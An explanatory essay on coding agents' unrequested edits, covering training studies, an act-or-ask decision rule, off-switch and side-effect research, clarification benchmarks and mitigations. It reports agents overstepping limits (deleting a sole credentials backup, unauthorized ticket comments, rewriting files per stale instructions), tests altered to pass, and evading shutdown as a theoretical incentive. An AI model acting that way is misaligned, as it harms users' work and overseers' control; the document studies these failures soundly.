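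Training only a small set of added weights, instead of the whole model, achieved nearly the same reduction. Zhu and colleagues take this as a sign that minimal editing is more a stylistic preference than a new skill. If so, preference training could make edits either smaller or larger. They also trained a version of the model on pairs of passing repairs, always marking the smallest as better than the largest. Its excess on unfamiliar bugs was 0.092, about half that of the model trained for correctness alone. Raters who consistently preferred the larger repair would presumably have the opposite effect, though the researchers did not test that.

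### Learning from examples of fixes

Developers also train models to imitate good answers. In *PAFT*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained three models on 1,535 pairs of faulty and corrected programs. In plain training, each model learned to reproduce the corrected program, and every token counted equally. PAFT counted tokens double if the corrected program shared them with the faulty one, which increased the penalty for failing to copy code that should stay the same.

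These are the results on Defects4J, a collection of real Java bugs. Edit size is the average number of characters changed in patches that passed.

| Model | Training | Bugs fixed on one attempt | Edit size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | none | 9.7% | 190.7 |
| | plain | 10.2% | 101.8 |
| | PAFT | 13.0% | 68.6 |
| OpenCoder-8B | none | 7.9% | 137.9 |
| | plain | 6.8% | 110.2 |
| | PAFT | 10.1% | 78.8 |
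| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | none | 5.8% | 142.9 |
| | plain | 6.1% | 93.5 |
| | PAFT | 10.1% | 80.7 |

The edit sizes are not fully comparable, because each version solved a somewhat different set of bugs. Unlike plain training, PAFT also trains the model on the prompt as well as the answer and presents small edits before large ones. When Yang and colleagues kept those features and removed only the double weighting, DeepSeek-Coder's average edit grew from 80.7 characters to 111.2. Quadrupling the weight instead of doubling it also made the average edit larger, at 106.9 characters, and the model fixed fewer bugs.

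One bug that shows the difference was a loop that stopped at the first option it should have skipped. The fix was to replace `break` with `continue`. The original DeepSeek-Coder rewrote the nearby logic and failed the tests. After plain training, it fixed the loop but added a check for empty values that the bug didn't require. After PAFT, it changed only the one word. The extra check looks very much like an unrequested improvement, and the model added it after training that used neither raters nor tests.

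### Why removing a habit doesn't reveal its source

A penalty for excess edits should reduce them whether the models learned to over-edit from raters, from tests, or from the billions of lines of code they were trained on. The success of PAFT and of Zhu and colleagues' training therefore shows that developers can reduce over-editing, but not what caused it.

Ke and colleagues trained models on tests alone and compared them with the same models before that training. This experiment is more informative than one that adds a remedy, because it adds a suspected cause. But it shows only that such training can enlarge edits. It doesn't explain why the models made some repairs larger than necessary even before the training.

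The setting also makes rewriting unusually easy, because each model wrote out a complete short program, and a new version took little more effort than a corrected copy. Agents in real projects usually edit files in place, where leaving a line alone takes no work. And a rewrite isn't an unrequested improvement if the model makes it only because it can't find the bug.

Larger models also provide some, weaker evidence. Mistral built Magistral Medium by applying reinforcement learning to its earlier model Mistral Medium 3, mostly on problems with checkable answers. In Zhu and colleagues' main results, Mistral Medium had an average excess of 0.13 when asked only to fix a function, and Magistral had 0.22. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 were trained from the same base model, and R1, which had far more reinforcement learning, had an excess of 0.23 compared with 0.20 for V3. That difference disappeared when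 the models were also asked to keep as much of the original code as possible, but the difference between the two Mistral models remained.

The models in each of these pairs differ in more than one way. For example, Magistral and R1 reason at length before they answer. That alone probably doesn't explain the larger edits, because turning reasoning on slightly reduced the excess for most of the models Zhu and colleagues tested in both modes. Two pairs are too few for a firm conclusion, but the direction is consistent with what Ke and colleagues found in small models.

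Neither the pairs nor the controlled experiments isolate the effect of training on human ratings. To measure it, researchers would need to give the same model an identical set of small edits to make just before and just after that training.

### Evidence against a simple training effect

Goel and colleagues found that the models that solved the most tasks also left the most unneeded code on one benchmark, but they did not find this pattern on the other. The pattern would be expected on both if training for correctness generally made agents over-edit. However, models differ in far more than the reward they were trained on, so neither result is much evidence about the effect of training by itself.

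A more serious problem for the argument is that agents are similar to developers. On average, the agents in the same study left about as much unneeded code as people did. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026), a study of GitHub pull requests, found that agents tended to make smaller and more localised changes than people. The agents may have received easier tasks, but neither comparison suggests that helpfulness training has made agents much worse than the people whose code they learned from.

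Imitation of human code may therefore explain much of the habit. The text used in the first stage of training includes a great deal of finished code and far fewer records of someone changing one line and leaving the rest alone. A model trained mostly on complete, well-guarded functions may produce one when asked to fix a bug. In PAFT, plain training on corrected programs reduced edit size by 20% to 47% on Defects4J, but those examples were all repairs, most of them small, so the result does not necessarily conflict with this explanation.

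Later training can also pass the habit on without rewarding it. Developers often train new models on successful runs by earlier ones, and a run counts as successful if its patch passes the tests, whatever else the patch contains. If those patches include unneeded code, the new model learns to add such code too, even if it never helped a patch pass. Goel and colleagues recommend removing unneeded code from these runs before training on them.

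The software around the model can also add to the excess. *Refine After Generation* (2026) compared 28 systems for repairing code, all of which produced larger patches than the reference fixes. Systems that repeatedly revised their patches exceeded the reference size by about 406%, far more than those that did not. Patch size overstates the excess, but the gap between the two groups suggests that part of the excess depends on how a system uses its model.

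Developers don't attribute the behavior to ratings either. Moonshot attributes Kimi K3's excessive proactiveness to training on long and difficult tasks, which is closer to premise 3 than to premises 1 and 2. Cursor's internal benchmark, built from its engineers' own sessions, suggests how this might happen. The median request is 390 characters long, and the median solution changes 181 lines. An agent trained on work like this has to fill in much that the request leaves out, and it may keep doing so when the user wants only one number changed.

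### Which premises stand

The argument that training rewards unrequested improvements is stronger for training on tests than for training on ratings. Ke and colleagues showed that a reward for correctness alone can enlarge edits and that the larger edits carry over to another language, which supports premises 3 and 4 for small models and short programs. But premise 3 needs two corrections. Some developers reward more than passing tests, and training favors unpenalized extra edits only when making them is an easier way to pass.

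Premise 1 holds for some quick judgements of finished answers, but it fails when developers judge how easy a patch is to review. Premise 2 is well supported for the length of chat answers but has almost no support for code edits. Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues may still be right that sycophancy keeps agents refactoring on request, but that wouldn't show that raters rewarded the edits themselves.

The evidence therefore supports only the narrower claim that helpfulness training can reward over-editing when it scores results and ignores how much of the existing work the model changed. Nobody has yet shown how much of current agents' tendency to make unrequested improvements comes from such training, and how much they would have learned from human code anyway.

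## How to tell initiative from overreach

An agent that acts or gives advice unprompted shows initiative if it stays within its mandate and overreaches if it doesn't. The agent often can't be sure which it is doing, because it has to guess what the user would take for granted. In these cases, it can help for the agent to weigh how likely the user is to want a change against how much trouble the change would cause them if they don't.

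### The case for acting unasked

A well-known programming rule favours tidying code without being asked. In *The Boy Scout Rule*, Robert C. Martin adapts the scouts' advice about campgrounds: "Always check a module in cleaner than when you checked it out". The rule applies no matter who made the mess.

Fowler (2011), in *Opportunistic Refactoring*, gives the fullest argument for unrequested improvements. He argues that developers who see unclear code should fix it at once or within a few minutes. If they are busy, they can make a note, but should come back the same day because a postponed repair often never happens. Small improvements then build up in the parts of a program that people visit most, where clean code is most useful. Without them, the code slowly degrades and every new feature takes longer. Fowler thinks most teams refactor too little, and is wary of anything that discourages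 it, such as strict ownership of files.

An agent seems well placed to follow this advice, because it has just read the code and can write a cleaner version in seconds, while the user may never do so.

An agent that notices a fault and says nothing is even harder to defend. The agent can report in one sentence of its final message that the timeout function leaves connections open. If it doesn't, the user may learn of the fault months later, when the server runs out of connections, and spend an afternoon finding the cause.

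The programmers' rule is a better argument for reporting faults than for fixing them unasked. A team adopts the rule and maintains the results together, so tidying is part of its members' job. Fowler adds that developers need good tests and the judgement to stop, because each repair reveals another. People also have limited time to tidy, whereas an agent can write fifty small improvements in a few minutes, and a person still needs as long as ever to review them. Messy code does no harm if nobody needs to understand or change it.

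### The case for restraint

Extra changes take time to review. Goel and colleagues cite earlier research on human developers, which found that reviewers favour small, focused changes and take longer over large ones. The size of a change also helps predict defects, and patches that mix several purposes distort the records researchers use to study where defects come from.

If a program fails, the user or a colleague also has to explain the line that caused it, even if nobody requested that line. A developer who tidied a function last month can usually say why, but an agent's session may have ended, and a new session may have no record of the reasons.

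The existing design may also have reasons that the agent can't see. The duplicated voice-search code in the Replit example looked like a flaw, but it kept two parts of the application separate. Code often doesn't show why it was written a certain way. The explanation may be in a contract, in somebody's memory or in the behaviour of a customer's old equipment, so an agent that finds no reason for odd code in the files it read can't conclude that there isn't one.

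Finally, the user has a right to decide which changes to make, without justifying the decision to the agent. A writer may keep a clumsy sentence because it sounds like them, and a programmer may want the smallest possible patch before a release and the tidying a week later. Better agents would make changes that are easier to review, easier to explain and less likely to break anything, which would weaken the other three arguments but not this one. This argument doesn't count against suggestions, because they leave the decision with the user.

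### A rule for acting, asking or leaving alone

When an agent notices a possible improvement and isn't sure whether the user would want it, six quantities matter. The example values are invented, and gains and losses are in minutes of the user's time.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | chance that the user wants the change | 0.6 |
| *B* | benefit if they want it | 10 |
| *R* | cost of reviewing it | 4 |
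| *q* | chance that it breaks something | 0.02 |
| *L* | loss if it does | 120 |
| *A* | cost of answering a question about it | 1 |

The alternatives can be compared with leaving the code alone. If the agent makes the change without asking, the user has to review it and risks breakage whether or not they wanted it, but benefits only if they did want it. If the agent asks first, the user always has to deal with the question, but has to review the change and risk breakage only if they say yes.

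```
act   =  pB − R − qL
ask   =  p(B − R − qL) − A
leave =  0
```

Subtracting the second line from the first shows that acting beats asking only if

```
(1 − p)(R + qL)  <  A
```

The left side is the expected time lost by making a change the user doesn't want, and the right side is the time it takes to find out whether they want it. With the example values, R + qL is 4 + 2.4, or 6.4 minutes. The best choice depends on *p*.

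| Chance the user wants it | Act | Ask | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −4.40 | −0.28 | leave alone |
| 0.6 | −0.40 | 1.16 | ask |
| 0.8 | 1.60 | 1.88 | ask |
| 0.9 | 2.60 | 2.24 | act |

Asking is worthwhile when *p*, the probability that the user would like the change, is above about 0.28, and acting without asking is better only when *p* is above 0.84. An agent that is 80% sure the user would like the change should therefore still ask.

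The benefit *B* doesn't appear in the comparison between acting and asking, because a user who wants the change gets it either way. An agent therefore needs the same level of confidence to make a major improvement without asking as it does to make a minor one. The benefit affects only whether the change is worth proposing at all.

Whether the agent should ask depends heavily on how much of the user's time the question takes. If the agent puts its suggestion in the final message, where reading and answering it takes 0.3 minutes, asking is best for any *p* between about 0.08 and 0.95. If the question interrupts a user who is concentrating and they lose more than 2.3 minutes, asking is never best, and the agent should act only if *p* is above 0.64. One question can also cover several similar changes, which reduces the time spent on each.

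Breakage can rule out a change altogether. In this example, if *q* is above 5%, the change isn't worth making even for a user who wants it. Dristi and Dwyer found a silent fault rate of 5.7% in older models' refactorings, just above that threshold.

### What the rule leaves out

The agent has to estimate *p* itself, and some errors do more harm than others. Suppose the true chance is 0.6 but the agent believes it is 0.9. It acts, which is worth −0.40 minutes on average. Asking would have been worth 1.16, so the user loses 1.56 minutes. If the true chance is 0.9 and the agent believes it is 0.6, it asks when it should have acted, and the user loses 0.36 minutes. In this example, overconfidence wastes more than four times as much time as excessive caution. The same bias could also make the agent overrate the change and underrate the risk, and these errors would add up.

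The rule also depends on the user answering correctly, which they can do only if they know the consequences. The agent therefore needs to look for any effect on callers who pass 0 and mention it in the question.

If the user loses *D* minutes of benefit while the question goes unanswered, acting is better than asking whenever (1 − p)(R + qL) is less than A + pD. But acting also has to be better than leaving the code alone, and at a *p* of 0.6 it isn't, however long the user takes to reply. An agent that works overnight therefore can't treat silence as a reason to go ahead with an optional change. It can finish the task and leave the question for the morning.

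An average can't account for some kinds of harm. The example loss of 120 minutes assumes that somebody can find and repair the fault, but no amount of work will recover customer records that are permanently lost. A fixed requirement to ask before any irreversible step might be a fairly small burden, since such steps seem to be rare. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million actions by agents built on its models and found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible. However, a model classified those actions using only partial information about what each agent was doing.

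When an agent judges whether an unrequested change is worthwhile, it can leave out trust and accountability. After one unwelcome surprise, a user may read every later patch more closely, so a single change can add review time long afterward. The user who merges the patch is also accountable for it, even though the agent judged the change worthwhile.

The calculation also cannot create permission, because it only predicts what the user would like. If *p* is very high and the downsides are tiny, the user would usually take the change for granted, so the rule and the mandate both allow it. If they conflict, the agent should follow the mandate, because the agent seeking an exception also estimates the numbers used to justify it.

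### An email assistant with two thresholds

The rule is a special case of an older one. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) sets out twelve principles for software that shares control with its user, including considering uncertainty about the user's goals, using dialogue to resolve important uncertainties, and minimising the harm from poor guesses.

Horvitz illustrated them with LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft's Outlook email program. When the user opened a message, LookOut used a classifier, initially trained on about 1,000 emails, to estimate the probability that they would want to schedule something. It then did nothing, asked, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment. Horvitz assigned a value to each choice, both for a user who wants the service and for one who doesn't, and derived two probability thresholds. The program should do nothing below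 the lower threshold, ask between the two, and act above the upper one. With the values from the timeout example, this method gives the same thresholds of 0.28 and 0.84.

The thresholds depend on the situation. An unwanted action does more harm when the user is deep in other work, so the program should require more confidence before acting. It should require less when a user who wants the service is in a hurry, because failing to act then does more harm. LookOut also adjusted its timing. Horvitz measured how long people read a message before turning to the calendar, and the program waited longer after long messages. A coding agent could similarly wait until it finishes the task to suggest optional changes.

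When a program is uncertain, Horvitz also recommended "doing less" but doing it correctly. If LookOut couldn't work out the exact time of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the right week and left the rest to the user. Similarly, an agent that suspects a function needs redesigning can make the requested edit and describe the problem.

LookOut had a much easier job than a coding agent. It had to recognise only one goal, it could learn from hundreds of occasions when the user did or didn't open the calendar, and if it guessed wrong, the user only had to close a window. A coding agent may notice dozens of possible improvements in a file, and it has little evidence of how the user would feel about most of them.

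### Deferring to a person who can say no

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a machine designed to serve a person has reason to let that person stop it. In the model, a robot is considering an action worth *U* to the person but doesn't know whether *U* is positive or negative. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or announce the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

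A rational person allows the action only if *U* is positive. The gain from waiting, compared with the better of the robot's other two options, is then

```
gain = min( E[U | U > 0] · P(U > 0),  E[−U | U < 0] · P(U < 0) )
```

Here *P* is a probability and *E* is an average over the cases named in the brackets. The first term is the gain over doing nothing, and the second is the gain over acting at once. Neither can be negative, so waiting is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better than both whenever the action could be either good or bad.

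In the example with *p* at 0.6, a wanted change saves 3.6 minutes and an unwanted one loses 6.4. Multiplied by their probabilities, these become 2.16 and 2.56. Waiting gains the smaller amount, 2.16 minutes, and the question takes one minute, which leaves 1.16, the same value as before. The act-or-ask rule is therefore a small off-switch game in which asking takes time.

The game shows that an agent has reason to defer because it is uncertain what the person wants. If the robot is certain, it should defer only if the person never makes mistakes. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly found, with a different model, that if people's decisions are imperfect, the robot will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain about their preferences.

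Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also considered people who make mistakes. A self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child a large off switch, because the child's decision would contain almost no information about whether the car is driving badly. Somewhat similarly, a tired user who approves a 600-line patch unread still has the right to decide, but their approval is weak evidence that the change is good. The researchers warn designers that an overconfident agent is hard to correct and an underconfident one is ineffective.

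In the basic game, the robot's only source of information is the person's decision. A coding agent has other sources, such as the program itself, which it should read to find out whether any caller passes 0 before it asks the user.

Sometimes the agent and the user each know something that the other doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a user wants an assistant to delete some files. Only the user knows which of two operating system versions the computer runs, and only the assistant knows which version the deletion code works on. All four combinations are equally likely.

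| | Code suits version 1.0 | Code suits version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks for approval, the user does best by approving only on version 2.0, and the average payoff is 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs the older code immediately and asks only when it has the newer code, so always asking isn't the best policy here, even with a perfectly rational user.

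This does little to justify unrequested improvements. In the example, the user asked for the deletion, so the assistant is choosing how to carry out a request, not adding to it. The assistant there also can't tell the user which code it has. Garber and colleagues prove that if one side can pass on everything it has observed, the other can make the decision alone without any loss. A coding agent can often pass on what matters in one sentence, such as "this would be shorter, but callers that pass 0 would then wait 30 seconds".

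### Penalties for side effects

Another approach limits how much the agent changes its environment, regardless of what the user wants. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposed attainable utility preservation, which reduces the agent's reward whenever an action changes the agent's ability to achieve other goals.

```
reward = task reward − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(nothing)| / Σ Qᵢ(nothing)
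```

Each Qᵢ measures how well the agent could pursue some other goal *i* after taking the action or after doing nothing. The vertical bars turn both gains and losses into positive numbers, and λ scales the penalty. Breaking a vase affects every goal that involves the vase, so it receives a large penalty even if nobody thought to forbid it.

The other goals can be generated at random, as Turner and colleagues did, and in one test five were enough. They tried the method in five small grid worlds, where an agent had to complete a task without, for example, pushing a crate irretrievably into a corner. The full method achieved the best outcome in all five worlds, while an ordinary learning agent failed in three.

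The agent's behavior depends on how the penalty is calculated and how strong it is. One version penalized differences between the world and how it would have been if the agent had never acted. An agent with this penalty was rewarded for saving a vase from the end of a conveyor belt. It saved the vase, collected the reward, then put the vase back so that it broke after all. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment removed the incentive to put the vase back. When the penalty's strength, λ, was above 1, the agents never reached their goal.

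Such a penalty is most useful where the calculation in minutes is weakest. Deleting the only copy of a password would make many goals unreachable, so the penalty would be high without anyone having to estimate a loss. But it would do little about ordinary unrequested improvements, because it measures impact and not permission. The line `timeout or 30` hardly affects what an agent can do next and is easy to undo using the project's history, so the penalty would be close to zero. A large redesign that the user had asked for would get a much higher penalty.

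The method also penalises gains. Turner and colleagues included them because an agent that evades shutdown keeps abilities it would otherwise have lost, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this. But the method would also penalise tidying that makes later work easier, because that is a gain too. And it would be harder to apply to an agent that edits a software project than to one with five possible moves on a grid, because estimating the effect of each edit on many other goals would be a hard problem.

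### Six hard cases

**A security hole beside the requested fix.** Suppose the timeout function also skips the check of the server's certificate, which would let an attacker impersonate the server. Almost every user would want that fixed, so *p* might be 0.95. But some companies use home-made certificates on internal servers, which would fail the check. Closing the hole is worth far more than 10 minutes, so suppose *B* is 300. If the repair has a 20% chance of breaking a connection and the other values stay the same, R + qL is 28 minutes. The repair is then well worth raising, but *p* would have to be above 0.96 for the agent to make it without asking. Because the hole is serious, the agent should report it in plain words at the top of its message. If an attack is under way and nobody answers, the agent can take the smallest step that the user could easily reverse.

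If the line an agent is editing has a typo in a comment, the agent should correct it, because that is within its mandate. Correcting a misspelling in the code itself can break the program. For example, the web's standard name for the header that identifies the previous page is `Referer`, with a missing "r", and if the agent corrects the spelling, the program will no longer find the header.

When a neighbouring test fails, the agent first needs to know whether it failed before the agent's own edit. If it passed before, repairing the damage is part of the task. If it was already failing, the user probably wants the failure gone, but the relevant *p* is the chance that they want the agent's particular repair. That chance is lower, because either the test or the code could be wrong. Changing the test to make it pass is the worst guess, since it removes the evidence of the problem. The agent should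 report the failure, and ask the user what to do if it prevents the patch from being merged.

**Extra tests.** Goel and colleagues found that 81.5% of agents' successful patches on SWE-bench Verified edited a test file. New tests take time to read but rarely break the program. If reviewing one takes 2 minutes and the expected damage is 0.1 minutes, the agent should add it without asking when *p* is above about 0.52. Where earlier bug fixes in the project came with tests, *p* is far higher than that, and the test is within the mandate. In a script that the user will run once and delete, *p* is probably lower. This reasoning applies to one or two tests of the fix. It weakens with each further test because the review time grows and the benefit shrinks.

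**A stale backup during a tidy-up.** In the cleanup task from Qu and colleagues, the only copy of the credentials was in a file called `.env.old`, which looks like rubbish. Three of the four agent products deleted it in the run that the researchers illustrate. A user who asks for a tidy-up may well want old files gone, so *p* could be 0.9, but deleting this one saves a few seconds and could lose days of work. Under a literal reading of the rule, the agent would leave the file alone without even asking, because the rule treats the risk of damage as the same whether or not the agent asks. But asking can change the risk here, since the user may know whether another copy exists. The agent should therefore delete the obvious rubbish, leave the backup and mention it to the user.

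A user who says "make it good" gives the agent a wide mandate, and most reasonable improvements fall within it. The user still assumes that the program will keep working, so callers who pass 0, for example, should keep their protection. Making a program faster and making it more readable may require opposite changes, so asking what "good" means at the start can save many questions later. The agent also needs a stopping point. The first few improvements are probably welcome, but as the remaining faults get smaller, the user is less likely to want the next improvement, and it still takes as much effort to review.

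### Agents that ask too little or too much

Under the rule, agents should ask the user in a wide range of cases, so it is useful only if they ask at the right times. Most research on when agents should ask is about missing requirements, not permission for optional extras. For both kinds of question, the agent has to notice that it doesn't know what the user wants.

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) rewrote the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified as short summaries that left out important details. A language model played the user and could answer questions from the full text. Unless the prompt encouraged questions, the agents almost never asked any, even when a great deal was missing. When required to ask, the agents solved up to 74% more issues than they did without questions.

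The researchers then randomly gave agents either the full issue or the summary and let them decide whether to ask questions. In a neutral prompt, they told agents that they could ask if anything was unclear, and in a strong prompt, that questions were critical to success.

| Model | Needed questions missed, neutral / strong | Needless questions, neutral / strong |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% / 18% | 8% / 3% |
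| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% / 10% | 0% / 36% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% / 6% | 46% / 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% |

The percentages are shares of issues. An issue counts as missed if the agent had only the summary and didn't ask, and as needless if it had the full text and asked anyway. Telling an agent to ask more can reduce missed questions but add needless ones. The stronger prompt mostly led Sonnet 3.5 and Llama to ask more questions, both needed and needless. Only Sonnet 4 missed fewer needed questions and also asked fewer needless ones.

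The content of the questions also mattered. Sonnet 4 read the code first and asked only what it couldn't find out itself. It averaged about four questions per issue, compared with six for Qwen 3 Coder, and got nearly as much information from the answers. DeepSeek-V2 often asked about implementation details the user couldn't have known.

These models are now old, but newer ones also fail to ask most of the questions they should. *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 419 incomplete programming tasks and 80 complete ones, with a limit of five questions per task.

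| Model | Questions asked that were needed | Needed questions that it asked |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 15% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45% | 32% |
| Grok 4.5 | 42% | 16% |
| GPT-5-mini | 21% | 14% |

GPT-5.5 asked mostly sensible questions but missed about 85% of the ones it needed to ask. The models ran at a low reasoning setting, so they might do better at a higher one.

Fang and colleagues propose a way to decide which questions are worth asking. For each candidate question, their system generates two plausible answers, writes three programs for each and runs all six on the same inputs. It keeps the question only if the two groups give reliably different results on at least one input. It would keep "Should a timeout of 0 mean no waiting?" but drop a question about a variable's name. With this method, GPT-5.5 asked 37% of the needed questions, and half of all its questions were needed.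 A coding agent could make a similar comparison before tidying a function. If the old and new versions behave differently, the agent should ask about the change or hold off. Even if they behave the same, the user may not want the change, because somebody has to read it.

Office agents also often guess when a request is ambiguous. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In 45 of them the request was ambiguous, such as a request to forward Alice's email about a plan when Alice had sent two with the same subject. Every model had instructions to ask a short question in such cases, but the models acted without asking in 38.8% of these runs, ranging from 20% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 62% for DeepSeek V3.2. They did so in 10.6% of runs when the item stood alone, but in 76.1% when it belonged to a thread, a series or another linked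 structure. This suggests the models often failed to notice the ambiguity, though some may have noticed it and guessed anyway.

The same study included tasks with a clear request and a tempting additional action. For example, an agent asked to reply to a customer about an outage might also comment on the linked internal ticket. Models made unauthorized changes in 11% of these runs. The researchers decided what each request permitted, and some users might have welcomed the comment.

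Evidence from ordinary use is somewhat more encouraging. Anthropic found that on complex tasks Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and that it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In a sample of its stops, 35% offered the user a choice between approaches, 13% clarified a vague request and 11% sought approval before an action. Anthropic cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments and may ask unnecessary questions. The figures also don't measure how many necessary questions it fails to ask.

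Agents may guess partly because of how they are trained. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) cites research that traces guessing to training on predicting the next piece of text, which teaches a model to fill in a missing detail instead of asking for it. In the paper's own tests, none of the trained versions learned to ask which of several contacts the user meant.

Training that rewards good questions has had more success. *Asking What Matters* (Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig, 2026) measured which missing details most affected whether an agent solved a task and which questions simulated users could answer. It then rewarded a small model for questions that met both standards. Agents solved as many incomplete issues with this model asking the questions as with GPT-5, and the small model asked 41% fewer. *ClarEval* (2026) found that most of the eleven coding agents it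 tested lacked systematic clarification skills, and it likewise treats one precise question as more useful than ten vague ones. Under the rule, better questions make asking less of a burden, so an agent that asks well should ask in more cases before it acts.

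## What keeps an agent to the request

Developers can train models to make smaller edits, but most people who use an agent can't retrain its model. They can still give the agent written instructions before it starts, require plans, permission requests and reviews while it works, or remove the excess from the finished patch. Each measure works better for some causes of unrequested changes than for others.

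| When | Measure | What it assumes about the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Before | written instructions | the agent doesn't know what the user wants and will comply once it does |
| During | a plan the user approves | the agent misjudges the scope in a way that an outline reveals |
| During | pauses for permission | the harness can recognise the unwanted actions |
| During | review by a second model | the agent overlooks excess that another reader would notice |
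| After | an audit by the model itself | the agent adds code it wouldn't defend if asked |
| After | pruning with tests | whatever the tests don't need is excess |

### One sentence about outdated instructions

Developers can record a project's conventions in an instruction file, which the agent loads at the start of each session. The file is called `CLAUDE.md` for Claude Code and `AGENTS.md` for Codex CLI. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* cites a survey of 441 company repositories in which 73.8% of such files had not changed since their first commit. If a team moves from `print` to a logging library but leaves the rule to use `print` in the file, every later agent receives an instruction that contradicts the code.

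To test what agents do then, the researchers built 40 small Python projects in which the file and the existing code used opposite conventions. They asked Claude Code and Codex CLI to add a feature to each. Each agent did every project four times, twice with an extra sentence in the user's own instruction file and twice without it, for 320 runs in total. The sentence told the agent to follow the existing code's conventions wherever the documentation disagreed with the code, and to list each disagreement in its final reply.

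| | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Choices in new code that matched the existing code | 4.2% | 91.4% |
| Codex CLI runs that rewrote existing code | 20 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Codex CLI runs that passed the tests | 78.8% | 100% |

In the 20 rewrites, Codex CLI removed a median of 198 lines from nine existing files. The researchers then restored the projects' original tests, which failed in 17 of 20. In one project, the agent replaced a set of named values called `Column` with plain strings, as the outdated file prescribed, and the tests could no longer import `Column`. Claude Code never rewrote existing code. It reported the conflict in 79 of 80 runs, but still followed the file in most of its choices.

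The agents were following the file, not their own preferences. For each kind of convention, the file's choice varied by project, calling for `print` in some and logging in others, for example. An agent that preferred logging and ignored the file would have matched it only about half the time. Without the sentence, the two agents matched the file in 90.1% of their choices.

The researchers attribute this to the model receiving the file as an instruction from the harness, but the code as output from a file-reading tool. Developers train models to rank tool output below instructions, so that an attacker can't redirect an agent with text hidden in a file. The added sentence also arrives as an instruction, and it settles this particular conflict.

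In every test project, however, the file was outdated. When a team is partway through adopting a new convention, the file may be right and most of the code old. The sentence would then make agents continue the old convention, although they would at least report the conflict.

### Asking for a small patch

General requests for restraint seem to have much less effect. *Refine After Generation*, the comparison of 28 code-repair systems, grouped them by whether their prompts asked for minimal changes. It then measured how many more lines each system's successful patches changed than the developers' patches did.

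| Instruction to keep changes minimal | Extra lines changed, relative to the developer |
|---|---|
| Explicit | +209% |
| Implicit | +50% |
| None | +191% |

Systems with an explicit instruction produced patches about as large as systems with none. This is weaker evidence than the instruction-file experiment because the researchers compared existing systems rather than adding or removing the instruction. Some developers may have asked for small patches because their systems made large ones. The systems also differ in their models and design, which may explain why those with only implicit guidance did best. The line counts also include tests and scripts that an agent may not treat as part of the fix.

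Following the two instructions also takes different kinds of work. The agent only has to compare a line in the file with the code to follow the sentence about outdated files, but it has to decide which of its own changes are excess to follow "keep the patch minimal". An agent that sees a check for empty input as part of a proper fix can add the check and still consider the patch minimal. Requests to preserve code did reduce excess in Zhu and colleagues' short functions, where changing one or two lines was enough and the rest of the function clearly worked.

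Developers have addressed this with more specific instructions. *Official Claude Prompting*, a newsletter guide, quotes text that Anthropic suggested for Claude Opus 4.5, which tends to overengineer. The agent should make only changes that are "directly requested or clearly necessary". Anthropic also specifies that a bug fix doesn't call for cleaning up the surrounding code and a simple feature doesn't need extra settings. Naming the usual extras leaves the agent less to interpret, but it still has to decide what is clearly necessary.

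Some harnesses also include an instruction to ignore unrelated bugs and broken tests. This should prevent unwanted repairs, but an agent might take it as a reason not to mention these problems. Telling the agent to report them without fixing them would avoid this.

Newer models may need fewer instructions. Anthropic removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations, according to its *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models*. Instructions about scope may still matter, because an evaluation that checks only whether the code works would give the same score to a patch with three unrequested changes as to one with none.

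### Plans and permission

Anthropic says Claude Code explores, plans and implements while the user watches, redirects it or steps away. A user who reads the plan before the agent edits anything can remove an unwanted step in seconds. The Replit user who wanted to move a microphone icon would probably have objected to a plan that included merging the voice-search code, and so avoided two tasks' worth of debugging.

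Plans are less useful for preventing small unrequested changes. For the timeout request, the plan would be to raise the default from 10 to 30, and the user would approve it. The agent makes the unrequested change later, when it chooses how to write the line. A plan detailed enough to show that choice would be nearly as long as the patch.

A plan restrains an agent only if someone has to approve it. OpenAI's *Codex Prompting Guide* advises developers to remove prompts that tell the model to announce a plan or give status updates as it works. Without these messages, users have fewer chances to notice that the agent is about to do more than they asked.

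Permission requests can miss unrequested improvements because they target risky actions. In OpenAI's Codex, the sandbox mode determines what the agent can technically do, such as where it can write files. The approval policy determines when it must ask first, for example before it leaves the sandbox, uses the network or runs a command outside a trusted set. Most unrequested improvements are ordinary edits to files the agent is allowed to change, so adding the line `timeout or 30`, for example, would not trigger a request.

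A harness could ask about every edit instead, but this would take a lot of the user's attention. In Goel and colleagues' pooled data, about 26% of the code blocks were not needed to pass the tests, so a user would have to read about four blocks to find an unneeded one. Many users would probably stop reading closely after approving a long run of acceptable edits.

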